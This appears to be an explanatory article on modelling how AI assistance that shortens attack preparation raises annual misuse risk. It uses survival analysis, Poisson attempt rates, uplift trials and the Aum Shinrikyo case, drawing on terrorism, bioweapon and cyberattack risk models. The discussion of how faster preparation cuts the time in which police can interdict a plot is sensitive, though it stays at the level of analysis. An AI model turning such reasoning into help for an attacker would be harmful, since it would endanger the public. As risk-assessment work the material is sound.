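# Modelling AI assistance as faster attacks: shorter preparation, more frequent attempts and annual risk

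## Attempts, success and time in models of AI misuse

A quantitative model of AI misuse estimates how much harm people will cause in a year by using artificial intelligence (AI) in attacks, and how much of that harm they would have caused without it. Researchers have built such models mainly for computer intrusions, terrorism and biological weapons. The estimates help AI developers and governments decide whether a system is safe enough to release, and with which safeguards. AI may make an attack more likely to succeed, but it can also save the attacker time. By writing code, searching documents or drafting plans, AI may shorten the preparation for an attack without changing its chance of success. Annual harm may still rise, and the size of the estimated increase depends on where the model includes time.

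### The four-factor product

The common starting point is a multiplication. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as attempt rate × success rate × severity, and call this a standard model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same three factors for cyberattacks and biological weapons and add up the results over the different routes of attack. At SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the attempt rate in two:

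annual risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × success probability × harm per success

They make the split because AI can give more people an incentive to attack and can also let each of them attack faster. In the three-factor version, a doubled attempt rate could reflect either effect. Kempkey and colleagues, for instance, judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise attempt rates, but their reason is a larger pool of capable attackers, not faster attacks. They also warn that their judgments express confidence in the direction of a change and do not imply that it is large.

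An attempt is a launched attack, whether or not it succeeds, so a plot that the police stop before launch does not count. The attempt rate, λ, is the expected number of attempts per year, by one attacker or by all attackers together. The success probability, p, is the chance that an attempt causes the intended harm. Multiplying λ by p gives the expected number of successful attacks per year, and multiplying that by the harm per success gives the expected annual harm. Either figure can serve as the annual risk.

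Suppose that 40 criminal groups each launch 5 attacks a year, that 2% of attacks succeed (p = 0.02), and that each success costs the victim $1 million. Then λ is 200 attacks per year, the expected number of successes is 200 × 0.02 = 4, and the expected loss is $4 million. If AI lets every group launch 10 attacks instead of 5 and changes nothing else, λ rises to 400 and the expected loss to $8 million. Doubling either p or the number of groups instead would also give $8 million. Defenders can't tell from the total which factor changed, and this matters because better-patched software lowers p, while arrests lower the number of groups.

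The expected number of successes in a year is different from the chance of at least one success, which never exceeds 100%. Four expected successes, for example, cannot mean a 400% chance of success. The two quantities are nearly equal only when the expected number is far below one. An expected 0.01 successes a year corresponds to a chance of about 1%.

The baseline is the estimated risk when attackers have no useful AI assistance. Murray and colleagues build theirs from historical frequencies, incident reports and the advice of specialists. Uplift is the change from the baseline that AI assistance causes, in the total risk or in a single factor. Anterola and colleagues express it as the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. A ratio is often easier to understand. In the example of the 40 groups, the uplift is $4 million a year as a difference, or a factor of two as a ratio.

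Measuring what speed contributes requires looking at each factor separately. The cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues uses their own illustrative estimates as inputs. In it, AI adds attacks and also raises the success probability on several routes, while the harm per success stays fixed. The total therefore combines two kinds of uplift and does not show how much of either comes from attackers working faster.

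### Rates, hazards and survival

None of the four factors is a length of time, so modelling speed requires terms from the statistics of waiting times. A rate is the expected number of events per unit of time, such as 200 attempts per year. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The survival function gives the chance that the event has not happened by a given time.

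Drinking glasses in a busy café, for example, have a constant hazard rate. They hardly wear out, and they break when somebody drops them, which is as likely to happen to a year-old glass as to a new one. If the hazard rate is 0.05 per month, roughly 5% of the remaining glasses break each month. The survival function is then an exponential curve, and the chance that a glass lasts t months is e^(−0.05t). About 74% of the glasses last six months, 55% last a year and 30% last two years. The average life is 1/0.05 = 20 months. A glass that has survived its first year is as likely to last another year as a new glass is to last its first, a property that statisticians call memorylessness.

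Many hazards change with time. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, estimated how long people who intend a biological attack would keep working at it before giving up. Of those who put in at least one month, 32% would still be working at it after three months, 16% after six, 8% after twelve and 4% after twenty-four. These figures are points on a survival function, with giving up as the event. Righetti drew on case studies of past plots and a survey of specialists and forecasters, and compared the results with data on how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. The uncertainty is wide, with a range of 2% to 30% for the twelve-month figure.

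About half of the remaining people give up each time the elapsed time doubles, so the hazard of giving up falls. It averages about 12% a month between the sixth month and the twelfth, and about 6% a month over the following year. The comparison with the café glass therefore fails here, because someone who has lasted a year is much less likely to give up in the next month than a beginner.

The same figures give an idea of how much saving time helps an attacker. About 8% of these people stay with a twelve-month project long enough to finish it. If AI cuts the work to six months, 16% do, even though they are no more determined than before.

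### Where speed enters

An attacker may give up or be discovered while still preparing. The detection rate, δ, is the hazard rate at which a plot in preparation is discovered, and the completion rate, μ, is the hazard rate at which it becomes ready and the attacker launches it. Interdiction means stopping a plot before launch, usually by arrest, seizure or disruption. Researchers who model terrorist plots treat launch and interdiction as competing risks, which means that only the first to happen counts.

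The speed-up factor, c, is the baseline time divided by the time with AI, so c = 2 means the work takes half as long.

If a plot needs exactly ten months of preparation, δ is constant at 0.1 per month, and discovery always leads to interdiction, the plot stays hidden for the full ten months with probability e^(−0.1 × 10), or about 37%. With c = 2, preparation takes five months and the probability rises to e^(−0.1 × 5), or about 61%. It rises because the police have five fewer months to discover the plot, even though δ is unchanged.

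Greater speed also lets a repeat attacker, who starts again after each attempt until stopped, make more attempts per year. An attacker who needs two months per attempt can make six in a year. With c = 2, the same attacker can make twelve, provided that the work AI shortens is what limits the pace and that targets, money and helpers do not run short first. A one-time attacker launches at most one attack but still benefits from shorter preparation, because there is less time in which to be caught.

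| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | attempt rate | expected number of attempts per year | 200 per year |
| p | success probability | chance that an attempt, once launched, causes the intended harm | 0.02 |
| μ | completion rate | hazard rate at which a plot in preparation becomes ready and the attacker launches it | 0.1 per month |
| δ | detection rate | hazard rate at which somebody discovers a plot in preparation | 0.1 per month |
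| c | speed-up factor | baseline time divided by time with AI | 2 |

### Reaching launch and succeeding after it

Both effects of speed enter the product through λ. Suppose people begin 100 of the ten-month plots every year, and p is 0.2. At the baseline, about 37 plots reach launch and 7.4 succeed. With c = 2, about 61 reach launch and 12.2 succeed. The share of plots that end in harm rises from 7.4% to 12.2%, although the success probability is 0.2 in both cases.

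In this example, AI makes a plot more likely to succeed, even though it doesn't change the chance that an attack succeeds once launched. When an analyst assumes that the success probability is the same with and without AI, they usually mean p, the chance that a launched attack succeeds. AI may still change the chance that a plot reaches launch.

The point at which an attack counts as launched depends on the kind of attack, and modellers place it differently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which describes SaferAI's cyber risk models, counts a ransomware attempt from the first try at breaking into the victim's system. A failure to find a target or build the tools therefore reduces the number of attempts per year but does not change p.

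Righetti uses six factors: the number of people with the necessary education and money, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also manage the operation in the real world, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The laboratory factor excludes law enforcement. The operational factor covers getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, setting up a working laboratory, avoiding detection and dispersing the virus. Most of these steps come before launch, but dispersal does not, so estimating p requires splitting the operational factor.

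The model also doesn't account for how the chance of avoiding detection depends on time. That chance is part of a single percentage for each group of people, which a user would have to adjust by hand to represent an attacker working twice as fast. In the main scenario, AI assistance raises the annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. The increase comes from changes in the shares of people who could make a virus and who would try to, while the operational percentages in the published estimates stay the same. If faster preparation also left the police less time to find the plot, the risk would rise further.

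In a computer intrusion, speed still matters after launch, because a defender may notice the intruder and cut off access before any damage is done. Holding p fixed means assuming that a faster intruder has no advantage at that stage. The available data on intrusions also mostly cover this later period. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) defines an attacker's time horizon as the whole period of pursuing a harmful objective, including preparation, and has separate categories for less than a day and for one to seven days because AI may shorten attacks that much. For evidence on cyberattacks, however, it uses dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before detection. Investigators typically start at the point of entry, and the scouting and tool-building before it may leave few traces or none. Preparation time, which determines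 how long a plot is open to discovery, is therefore harder to measure than dwell time.

### What a completion test leaves out

Much of the evidence on uplift comes from trials in which people work on a task with AI and researchers measure how many complete it or how far they get. One of Righetti's thresholds for worrying capability is based on such a trial. A system crosses it if a randomised trial finds that the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can produce an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months is ten percentage points higher with AI than without it.

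Counting only completions within a time limit can miss a gain in speed or make it look like a gain in ability. Suppose a participant would finish in ten weeks unaided and finishes in five with AI. The trial records one completion either way, so the measured uplift is zero, although c for this person is 2. Outside the trial, the same person would be open to discovery for half as long and could fit up to twice as many rounds of work into a year. Another participant might need sixteen weeks unaided and eight with AI. This person now finishes within the three-month limit and is counted as newly able to do the task, although only the time taken has changed. Recording finishing times as well as the number of people who finish would address both problems.

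Even finishing times are of little use when hardly anybody finishes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus using either Beam, an AI model not yet released at the time, or another model, Kimi K3. The researchers scored participants on their success in meeting a sequence of indicators. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The researchers concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but cautioned that the sample was small and contained an outlier. Because the trial tested whether novices could do the work at all, it leaves c unknown for attackers with more training, who might manage without AI and would use it only to finish sooner.

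## Why more frequent attempts raise annual risk when each is no likelier to succeed

If AI lets attackers try three times as often and leaves each attempt's chance of success unchanged, the expected number of successful attacks triples. The chance of at least one success in the year rises by a smaller factor, and sometimes hardly at all. The increase depends on how many attempts attackers already made and on whether attempts tend to fail for the same reason.

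### From attempts to successes

The usual starting assumption is that attempts follow a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive at a constant average rate and one attempt doesn't change the chance of another. If attempts average λ per year, the chance of exactly n attempts in a year is e^(−λ) × λⁿ/n!, where n! stands for n × (n − 1) × … × 1. At λ = 2, about 14% of years have no attempt, 27% have one, 27% have two and 32% have three or more.

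Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A year with n attempts passes without a success only if all n fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying this by the chance of having n attempts, and adding up over every possible n, gives the chance of a year without any success:

Σ e^(−λ) × λⁿ/n! × (1 − p)ⁿ = e^(−λ) × e^(λ(1 − p)) = e^(−λp)

The middle step holds because xⁿ/n!, summed over all n from zero upwards, equals eˣ, with x = λ(1 − p). The chance of at least one success in the year is therefore 1 − e^(−λp).

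Successes themselves form a Poisson process with the slower rate λp. The chance of at least one, like the expected number, therefore rises equally whether λ or p triples. The figures for p = 5% are:

| Attempts per year (λ) | Expected successes (λp) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 60 | 3 | 95.0% |
| 180 | 9 | 99.99% |

Going from 2 attempts a year to 6 triples the expected number of successes and multiplies the chance of at least one by 2.7. Going from 60 to 180 also triples the expected number, but the chance of at least one rises only from 95% to nearly 100%, because almost every year already has a success and further attempts mostly add second, third and later ones.

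Forecasts of very large terrorist attacks show the same flattening. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used records of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 to estimate how likely a deadly attack is to kill at least 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York on 11 September 2001. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 111,000 to 1 in 29,000, depending on the curve they fitted to the data. They then forecast the chance of at least one attack of that size in ten years, changing only the number of deadly attacks per year. The chance was 4–12% with 400 attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000 and 64–94% with 10,000. On the highest estimates, the first fivefold increase in attacks roughly quadruples the chance, and the second only doubles it.

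These rates leave out attempts that killed nobody, but they cover a period when deadly attacks became much more frequent without becoming more severe. The number of deadly attacks worldwide rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed ten or more people stayed at about 8%.

### Expected number or chance of at least one

For frequent crime, the expected number of successes is more useful than the chance of at least one. The 40 criminal groups in the earlier example are expected to succeed four times a year, so the chance of at least one success is already 98%. Doubling their attempts raises that chance only to 99.97%, but doubles the expected loss from $4 million to $8 million.

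Murray and colleagues report expected annual losses for their nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattack. Because expected loss is a product of several factors, they can also divide an increase among those factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's multiplier. For example, if attempts per attacker triple and the success probability rises by half, attempts account for ln 3/(ln 3 + ln 1.5), or 73% of the increase. Attempts per attacker did not make the largest contribution in any of the nine scenarios. This is weak evidence about real attackers, since most of the estimates came from a language model that the researchers prompted to answer as various cybersecurity experts. The reasons given in the model's answers included a higher risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure for launching more attacks. These are reasons to doubt that attackers would use saved time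 to attack again, but they don't change the calculated effect on annual risk if attackers do.

People usually want to know whether a rare catastrophe will happen at all, so Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, calculates the chance of at least one attack. In his numerical example, two terrorist groups each have a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a nuclear weapon or the material for one, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5.6% chance of ending in a nuclear attack, including the chances of acquiring, building and delivering the bomb. The resulting chance of nuclear terrorism is 3.4% per year and 29% over ten years. If the groups made three times as many attempts with the same chance of success, the ten-year figure would be about 64%.

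Bunn then multiplies the 29% by an assumed cost of $4 trillion to get an expected loss of $1.17 trillion per decade. This treats a second attack in the same decade as costing nothing. Multiplying the expected number of attacks, 0.34, by the same cost gives $1.34 trillion, so the two methods differ little at his attempt rate. With three times as many attempts, they give about $2.5 trillion and $4 trillion. A model that calculates losses from the chance of at least one attack will therefore understate the effect of frequency, unless the first attack would prevent or replace the later ones.

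Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. That chance can be far more sensitive to frequency than either of the other measures. In the example of the 40 groups, if attempts are independent, doubling them raises the chance of losing more than $10 million in a year from about 0.3% to 18%. An insurer with $10 million in reserve would care much more about that change than about the average loss doubling.

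### Attempts that fail for the same reason

All these calculations treat attempts as independent. Clauset and Woodard make a similar assumption about the size of attacks. They consider it reasonable for worldwide data over decades but say it would be foolish to expect it to hold strictly at a small scale. A single group's attempts share the same people, equipment and plan, so if the plan cannot work, repeating it will not make success more likely.

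Suppose 10% of groups have a method that works half the time and the other 90% have none that works. The average success probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, as before. A randomly chosen group has a 0.1 × (1 − 0.5²) = 7.5% chance of at least one success in two attempts, and a 0.1 × (1 − 0.5⁶) = 9.8% chance in six. The chance can never exceed 10%, however fast the group works, because 90% of groups will fail every time.

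With independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from 9.8% to 26.5%. (These figures are slightly higher than the 9.5% and 25.9% in the table above because the number of attempts is now exactly two or six, whereas a Poisson process includes years with none.) The expected number of successes per group triples from 0.1 to 0.3 whether attempts are independent or only some groups have a working method. In the second case, the groups with a working method have all the successes and average three each when they make six attempts.

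This makes the source of the extra attempts important. Three groups that make two attempts each will launch six attacks, the same as one group that makes six. But three groups have three chances that one of them has a working method:

| | Chance of at least one success, independent attempts | Chance if 10% of groups have a working method |
|---|---|---|
| One group, 2 attempts | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| One group, 6 attempts | 26.5% | 9.8% |
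| Three groups, 2 attempts each | 26.5% | 20.9% |

Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker with AI, divided by the same product at the baseline. Tripling either number gives a volume uplift of three. This measure is adequate for the expected losses they report, but at the same volume uplift, a rare catastrophe could be much more likely if AI brings in new groups than if it makes existing groups faster. That difference would shrink if the new groups all relied on the same faulty plan, perhaps because they had consulted the same AI model.

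The same problem arises in cybercrime. Murray and colleagues distinguish an attack on a single target from a campaign, in which an attacker may send phishing emails to thousands of people. Every message in a campaign is built on the same research and story. A poor story lowers the chance of success with every recipient, so a thousand emails are much less informative than a thousand separately prepared attempts. In their model of criminals who steal and sell passwords, they assume that the criminals always complete the preparation, and they include its quality in the success probabilities of later steps. An average probability can account for that quality correctly without showing that good and bad results come in batches.

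The same arithmetic applies when there is only one group and an analyst is unsure how capable it is. An analyst who thinks there is a 10% chance that the group has a method that works half the time may reasonably summarise this as p = 5%. For six independent attempts, the formula then gives a risk of 26.5%, but the analyst's actual beliefs imply 9.8%. Models of rare attacks should therefore calculate the risk for each possible value of p and then average the results.

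Attempts may also bunch in time. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published comment on Clauset and Woodard's paper, points to research that models terrorism as a self-exciting process, in which each attack temporarily makes others more likely. Bunching doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it lowers the chance that any given year has at least one. As an extreme example, suppose a group averages two attempts a year by making ten in one year out of every five. If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a randomly chosen year is 8.0%, compared with 9.5% for the Poisson process. If the group triples its attempts and keeps the same pattern, the chance rises to 15.7%, compared with 25.9%.

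### Learning between attempts

Groups can also get better with practice, which makes frequent attempts more dangerous. *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a study by Brian Jackson and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, argues that a terrorist group that cannot learn depends largely on chance, including whether its members already have the skills they need. A group that learns can improve those skills and find ways round security measures.

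Suppose a group's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure adds one percentage point to the next attempt's chance. If the group makes two attempts in a year, the chance of at least one success is 3.0%. If it makes six, the chance is 19.3%. Tripling the attempts therefore multiplies the chance by more than six. If every attempt instead had a 1.5% chance of success, tripling them would raise the annual chance from 3.0% to only 8.7%.

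In this example, AI does not improve the group's chance of success on any given attempt, whether its first, second or a later one. But the average success probability across the year's planned attempts rises from 1.5% to 3.5%, because the group gets further along its learning curve. A researcher who compared only the averages might conclude that AI had improved the attacks themselves. To detect the effect of speed, the researcher would need to compare attempts that followed the same number of failures.

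Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, looked for learning of this kind in 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations between 1970 and 2017, as well as in grant applications and start-up companies. They counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person, and used the number of wounded to measure how well a failed attack had gone. In runs of failures that ended in success, the penultimate attempt tended to wound more people than the first, which should not have happened if success were purely luck. But the runs were also longer than luck alone would produce, and learning should have made them shorter.

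A mixture of capable and incapable groups would also produce long runs of failures, as in the example where 90% have no working method. Yin and colleagues tested this by comparing the first attacks of organisations that later succeeded with those of organisations that never did, and found no significant difference in the number of wounded. This result makes an initial gap in ability less likely, but the number of wounded is a crude measure and might not reflect differences in money, training or leadership.

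Their own explanation treats an attempt as a collection of parts. For each part, the group either makes a new version, which takes time and may turn out worse, or reuses the best version from its recent attempts, which takes no time. Groups that draw on enough past attempts keep what works, so they improve and speed up together, while groups that draw on too few keep replacing good parts and get stuck. This account fits the records, in which organisations that eventually killed someone left shorter and shorter gaps between their failed attacks and the others did not. The difference appeared very early in the sequence, although for terrorist organisations it was only just statistically significant.

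Speeding up a group does not by itself make it succeed, because in this model groups become faster as a result of learning. A stuck group that used AI to make new versions in half the time would produce twice as many attempts of the same quality. Stuck groups are not rare, since the number of organisations that gave up without a success was within an order of magnitude of the number that succeeded.

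RAND divides learning into four processes: acquiring information, interpreting it, passing it round the group and storing it. More frequent attempts supply more information, but the group still needs to work out why an attack failed and tell the right people. If those steps take three months, the group will not learn a new lesson every week, even if it shortens the rest of its preparation to a week.

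### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo kept attempting attacks despite years of failure. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, dates its first attempted biological attack to April 1990 and describes two more in June 1993. All three took place in Tokyo, and none caused any reported injuries. In June 1994 the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. Another biological attempt, in March 1995, failed because a member chose not to load the devices. Shortly afterwards, on 20 March, cult members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing twelve people and injuring nearly 3,800.

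*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a paper on a different group, puts the number of Aum's failed biological attempts at ten. If each attempt had independently had a 5% chance of success, ten failures would have been the most likely outcome, with a probability of 60%. Even with a 26% chance of success per attempt, all ten would have failed about 5% of the time. If the attempts were independent, we can therefore infer little from the ten failures about each attempt's chance of success.

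Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at biological attacks probably weren't independent. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* concludes that the cult most likely never obtained an effective biological agent, and that it would still have faced several other obstacles if it had. If so, its attempts all had the same fatal flaw, and thirty would have been no more likely to produce a success than ten.

The most important thing the cult learned was to change weapons. Bleek describes a process of trial and error in which the cult pursued both biological and chemical weapons, and eventually replaced the biological ones with chemical ones. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, even decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If faster attempts had led him to that conclusion sooner, they would have increased the danger even though every biological attempt still failed.

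It is less clear that Aum Shinrikyo would have made more attempts if each had taken less time to prepare. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports on a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, whose team interviewed former members. The study found that senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, so he did not always learn of failures. It also found that police activity, although "remarkably lax", caused the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times. After the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, according to Bleek, the cult feared a raid, dismantled its facilities and did not revive the biological programme until 1992, an interruption unrelated to how long an attempt took to prepare.

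Danzig compared the danger from such cults to Russian roulette, in which one of the chambers eventually "turns out to be loaded". The comparison suits attempts that share a flaw, because repeating the same flawed attempt more often adds no risk, while moving on to a different approach does. Bleek warns against generalising from a single, very odd case, but he infers from it that failed attacks may be a sign of more successful ones to come.

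### Defenders who adapt and targets that run out

Defenders can also learn from a failed attack. In 1993 police collected samples after neighbours complained about one of Aum's releases, but according to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the subway attack. He argues that a strong response to early, less serious offences can make later ones less likely.

When defenders do respond, frequent attempts can make a method steadily less likely to work. Suppose that p starts at 5%, and that defenders learn enough from each attempt to cut the next one's chance of success by a fifth. Two attempts then give 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 expected successes, and six give about 0.18. Tripling the attempts only about doubles the expected number of successes, which stays below 0.25 however many attempts use this method.

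The result is different if defenders improve at fixed times. If they review their security every January and change nothing in between, p stays at 5% all year, and six attempts give the full 0.3 expected successes. A fast attacker benefits by making more attempts before the review. Anyone modelling annual risk therefore needs to specify whether defences improve with each attack or with time.

Murray and colleagues leave defenders' reactions out of their initial models because they expect attackers to adopt AI before defenders do. They acknowledge this limitation and note that attackers, defenders and the police constantly adapt to one another, so their estimates of volume uplift are most reliable over periods too short for defenders to respond. Over several years, the estimates may overstate the effect of more frequent attempts.

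Attackers may also respond to defences by making fewer attempts. In Bunn's model, the number of attempts depends partly on how likely the groups think they are to succeed. He considers security improvements that halve the success of thefts from nuclear sites, cut the success of black-market purchases by 40% and, as a result, discourage a fifth of all attempts. By his equations, these changes lower the ten-year chance of nuclear terrorism from 29% to about 14%, compared with about 17% if no attempts were discouraged. Conversely, if AI makes attackers think they are more likely to succeed, they may try more often, even if they are wrong.

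Finally, there may not be enough targets. Suppose 100 companies are worth attacking and a group tries each at most once a year, with p = 5%. Sixty attempts give three expected successes. With time for 180 attempts, the group could still make only 100, so it would expect five successes instead of nine. Trying the same companies again helps if the earlier attempts failed through bad luck, such as an employee happening to notice something odd, but not if the companies have no weakness the group can exploit.

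Targets usually differ in difficulty, too. Bunn expects terrorists to choose the nuclear sites with the weakest security, because those offer the best chance of success. If attackers start with the easiest targets, more frequent attempts take them to harder ones, which lowers their average probability of success. Once they have tried every worthwhile target, the number of further attempts depends on how quickly new targets appear.

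## Putting a shorter preparation time into a time-to-event model

Preparation times vary between plots, so a risk model needs a distribution of times instead of a single length. The survival function, here the share of plots not yet ready at time t, describes this distribution. Two standard models represent a change in it differently. An accelerated failure time model speeds up every plot's preparation, while a proportional hazards model raises the chance of finishing at every moment. The claim that AI makes attackers twice as fast can therefore mean quite different things in the two models.

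### Rescaling the clock

If S_0(t) is the survival function at the baseline and S_AI(t) is the one with AI, the accelerated failure time model is

S_AI(t) = S_0(ct)

With c = 2, the share of plots still unready after three months with AI equals the share still unready after six months without it. The mean and every percentile of preparation time fall by half. "Failure" here means that a plot becomes ready for launch. The term comes from engineering, where the event is usually the breakdown of a part.

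*A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. If testers run 112 loads a week, 14 times as many, they can expect the bearing to have a median life of about ten months, provided it still survives the same number of loads. The matching assumption for an attack is that AI leaves the work unchanged and the attacker finishes it sooner.

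Medical researchers usually report the inverse of c, which they call a time ratio. *Survival Analysis Part II* (Bradburn, Clark and colleagues, 2003) uses the example of a lung cancer trial in which adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy gave a time ratio of about two, meaning the cancer took about twice as long to return. An attacker with c = 2 has a time ratio of 0.5.

### Multiplying the hazard

A proportional hazards model multiplies the completion rate, μ, by the same number r at every moment. The survival function then becomes

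S_AI(t) = S_0(t)^r

because the chance of remaining unready depends exponentially on the total hazard accumulated so far. If 80% of plots are unready after three months at the baseline, doubling the hazard leaves 0.8² = 64% unready. The number r is a hazard ratio, and in general it differs from the speed-up factor.

The two models agree when μ is constant. The baseline survival function is then e^(−μt), and doubling either the speed or the hazard changes it to e^(−2μt). The models also agree, after a conversion, for the Weibull distribution, whose survival function is e^(−(t/η)^k). The parameter η sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard rises over time (k above 1) or falls (k below 1). Replacing t with ct multiplies the exponent by c^k, so a speed-up factor of c corresponds to a hazard ratio of c^k. With k = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard, while doubling the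 hazard corresponds to a speed-up factor of only 1.41. Escobar and Meeker note that the Weibull family, which includes the exponential distribution (k = 1), is the only one in which both models can hold at once.

### A plot with two stages

Suppose that preparation has two stages, one after the other, and that the length of each is exponentially distributed with a mean of 135 days. These numbers roughly reproduce the mean of 270 days, and the range of 33 to 750 days for 95% of plots, that Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, estimated from court records and other public sources. The share of plots not yet ready after t days is

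S_0(t) = e^(−t/135) × (1 + t/135)

The 1 in the brackets accounts for plots still in their first stage, and t/135 for those in their second. After 90 days about 86% of plots are unready and 14% are ready. If AI halves the length of both stages, the share ready by day 90 rises to 38%, the baseline share for day 180. Doubling the hazard instead raises the day-90 share to 1 − 0.856² = 27%.

| Share of plots ready by | Baseline | Both stages take half as long | Hazard doubled |
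|---|---|---|---|
| day 30 | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| day 90 | 14% | 38% | 27% |
| day 180 | 38% | 75% | 62% |
| day 365 | 75% | 97% | 94% |

AI raises the hazard most, in relative terms, at the beginning. To be ready in the first few days, a plot must get through both stages quickly, and AI doubles the rate of each, so the hazard is almost four times the baseline. The ratio falls to 2.9 by day 90 and slowly approaches two. A modeller who doubles the hazard throughout therefore misses much of the early gain, which matters a great deal when plotters must finish before the police stop them. The mean preparation time in that model falls only from 270 days to 169, a factor of 1.6.

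If preparation has a minimum length, a proportional hazards model cannot shorten that minimum. In the earlier example, where every plot needs exactly ten months, the completion rate is zero until the tenth month. Multiplying zero by any hazard ratio still gives zero, so no plot becomes ready sooner.

*A flexible parametric accelerated failure time model* (2020) recommends rescaling time when an influence multiplies durations and using a hazard ratio when it multiplies the hazard. AI that writes code or drafts plans faster mostly shortens durations. But some attackers mainly wait for an opportunity, such as a company accidentally exposing a server to the internet. If AI lets them watch twice as many companies, it doubles the hazard of finding such a mistake, which a hazard ratio describes directly.

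The baseline distribution can matter as much as the choice between the models. With a single exponential stage averaging 270 days, 28% of plots would be ready by day 90 at baseline and 49% with c = 2. AI multiplies the share by 1.7, compared with 2.7 for two stages with the same mean preparation time and speed-up factor.

### Attackers with different skills

Differences between attackers make hazard ratios hard to interpret. Suppose that half of all groups are skilled and become ready at a constant rate of 0.2 per month, while the other half become ready at 0.05 per month, and that AI doubles both rates. At the start, the average hazard is 0.125 per month without AI and 0.25 with it, a ratio of 2. After six months, the average among groups that are still preparing is 0.093 without AI and 0.143 with it, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio falls even though AI still doubles every group's rate,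 because more of the skilled groups have finished preparing with AI and a larger share of those left are slow.

*Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) describes this problem and recommends accelerated failure time models instead. In the example, half the groups are ready after 6.4 months without AI and after 3.2 months with it, so comparing these times gives the correct factor of two even if the analyst doesn't know which groups are skilled.

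Comparing times is less simple if AI helps some groups more than others. Suppose that preparation times are exponential with a mean of ten months, and that AI makes half of the groups three times as fast and does nothing for the rest. The time by which a quarter of groups are ready falls from 2.9 months to 1.5, a factor of 1.9. The time by which 90% are ready falls from 23.0 months to 16.5, a factor of 1.4, because most of the slowest groups get no help. *The causal interpretation of acceleration factors* (2024) shows that a ratio of percentiles remains meaningful in such cases, but that a model with one constant factor must be wrong. An average speed-up from a trial would then understate how much sooner the fastest groups become ready.

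### When AI speeds up only part of the work

An attack usually involves some work that AI can do and some that it can't. Take a plan that needs 12 months, of which the attacker spends four on learning and design, and the other eight on getting materials, training helpers and assembling a weapon. If AI cuts the learning and design to one month and changes nothing else, the total falls to nine months and c is 12/9 = 1.33. More generally, if AI makes a fraction f of the baseline time s times faster, the overall factor is

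c = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

In the example, f is 1/3 and s is 4, which gives 1/(2/3 + 1/12) = 1.33. Even if AI made the design instant, the attacker would still need eight months, so c could not exceed 1.5. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

Applying the fourfold speed-up to the whole plan would greatly overstate its effect. At a constant detection rate of 0.1 per month, a plot has a 30% probability of staying hidden for 12 months and a 41% probability of staying hidden for nine. If the whole plan took only three months, the probability would be 74%.

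The total length of the plan, in months, depends more on how much of the work AI can speed up than on how fast it makes that work:

| Work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Four times as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of the 12 months | 10 | 9 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 8 of the 12 months | 8 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 11 of the 12 months | 6.5 | 3.75 | 2.1 | 1 |

If AI already makes four months of work four times faster, that work takes one month, so further improvement at the same tasks can save at most one more month. Extending the same speedup to another four months of work saves three months. A new system that can help with purchasing or laboratory work might therefore matter more than one that is much better at design.

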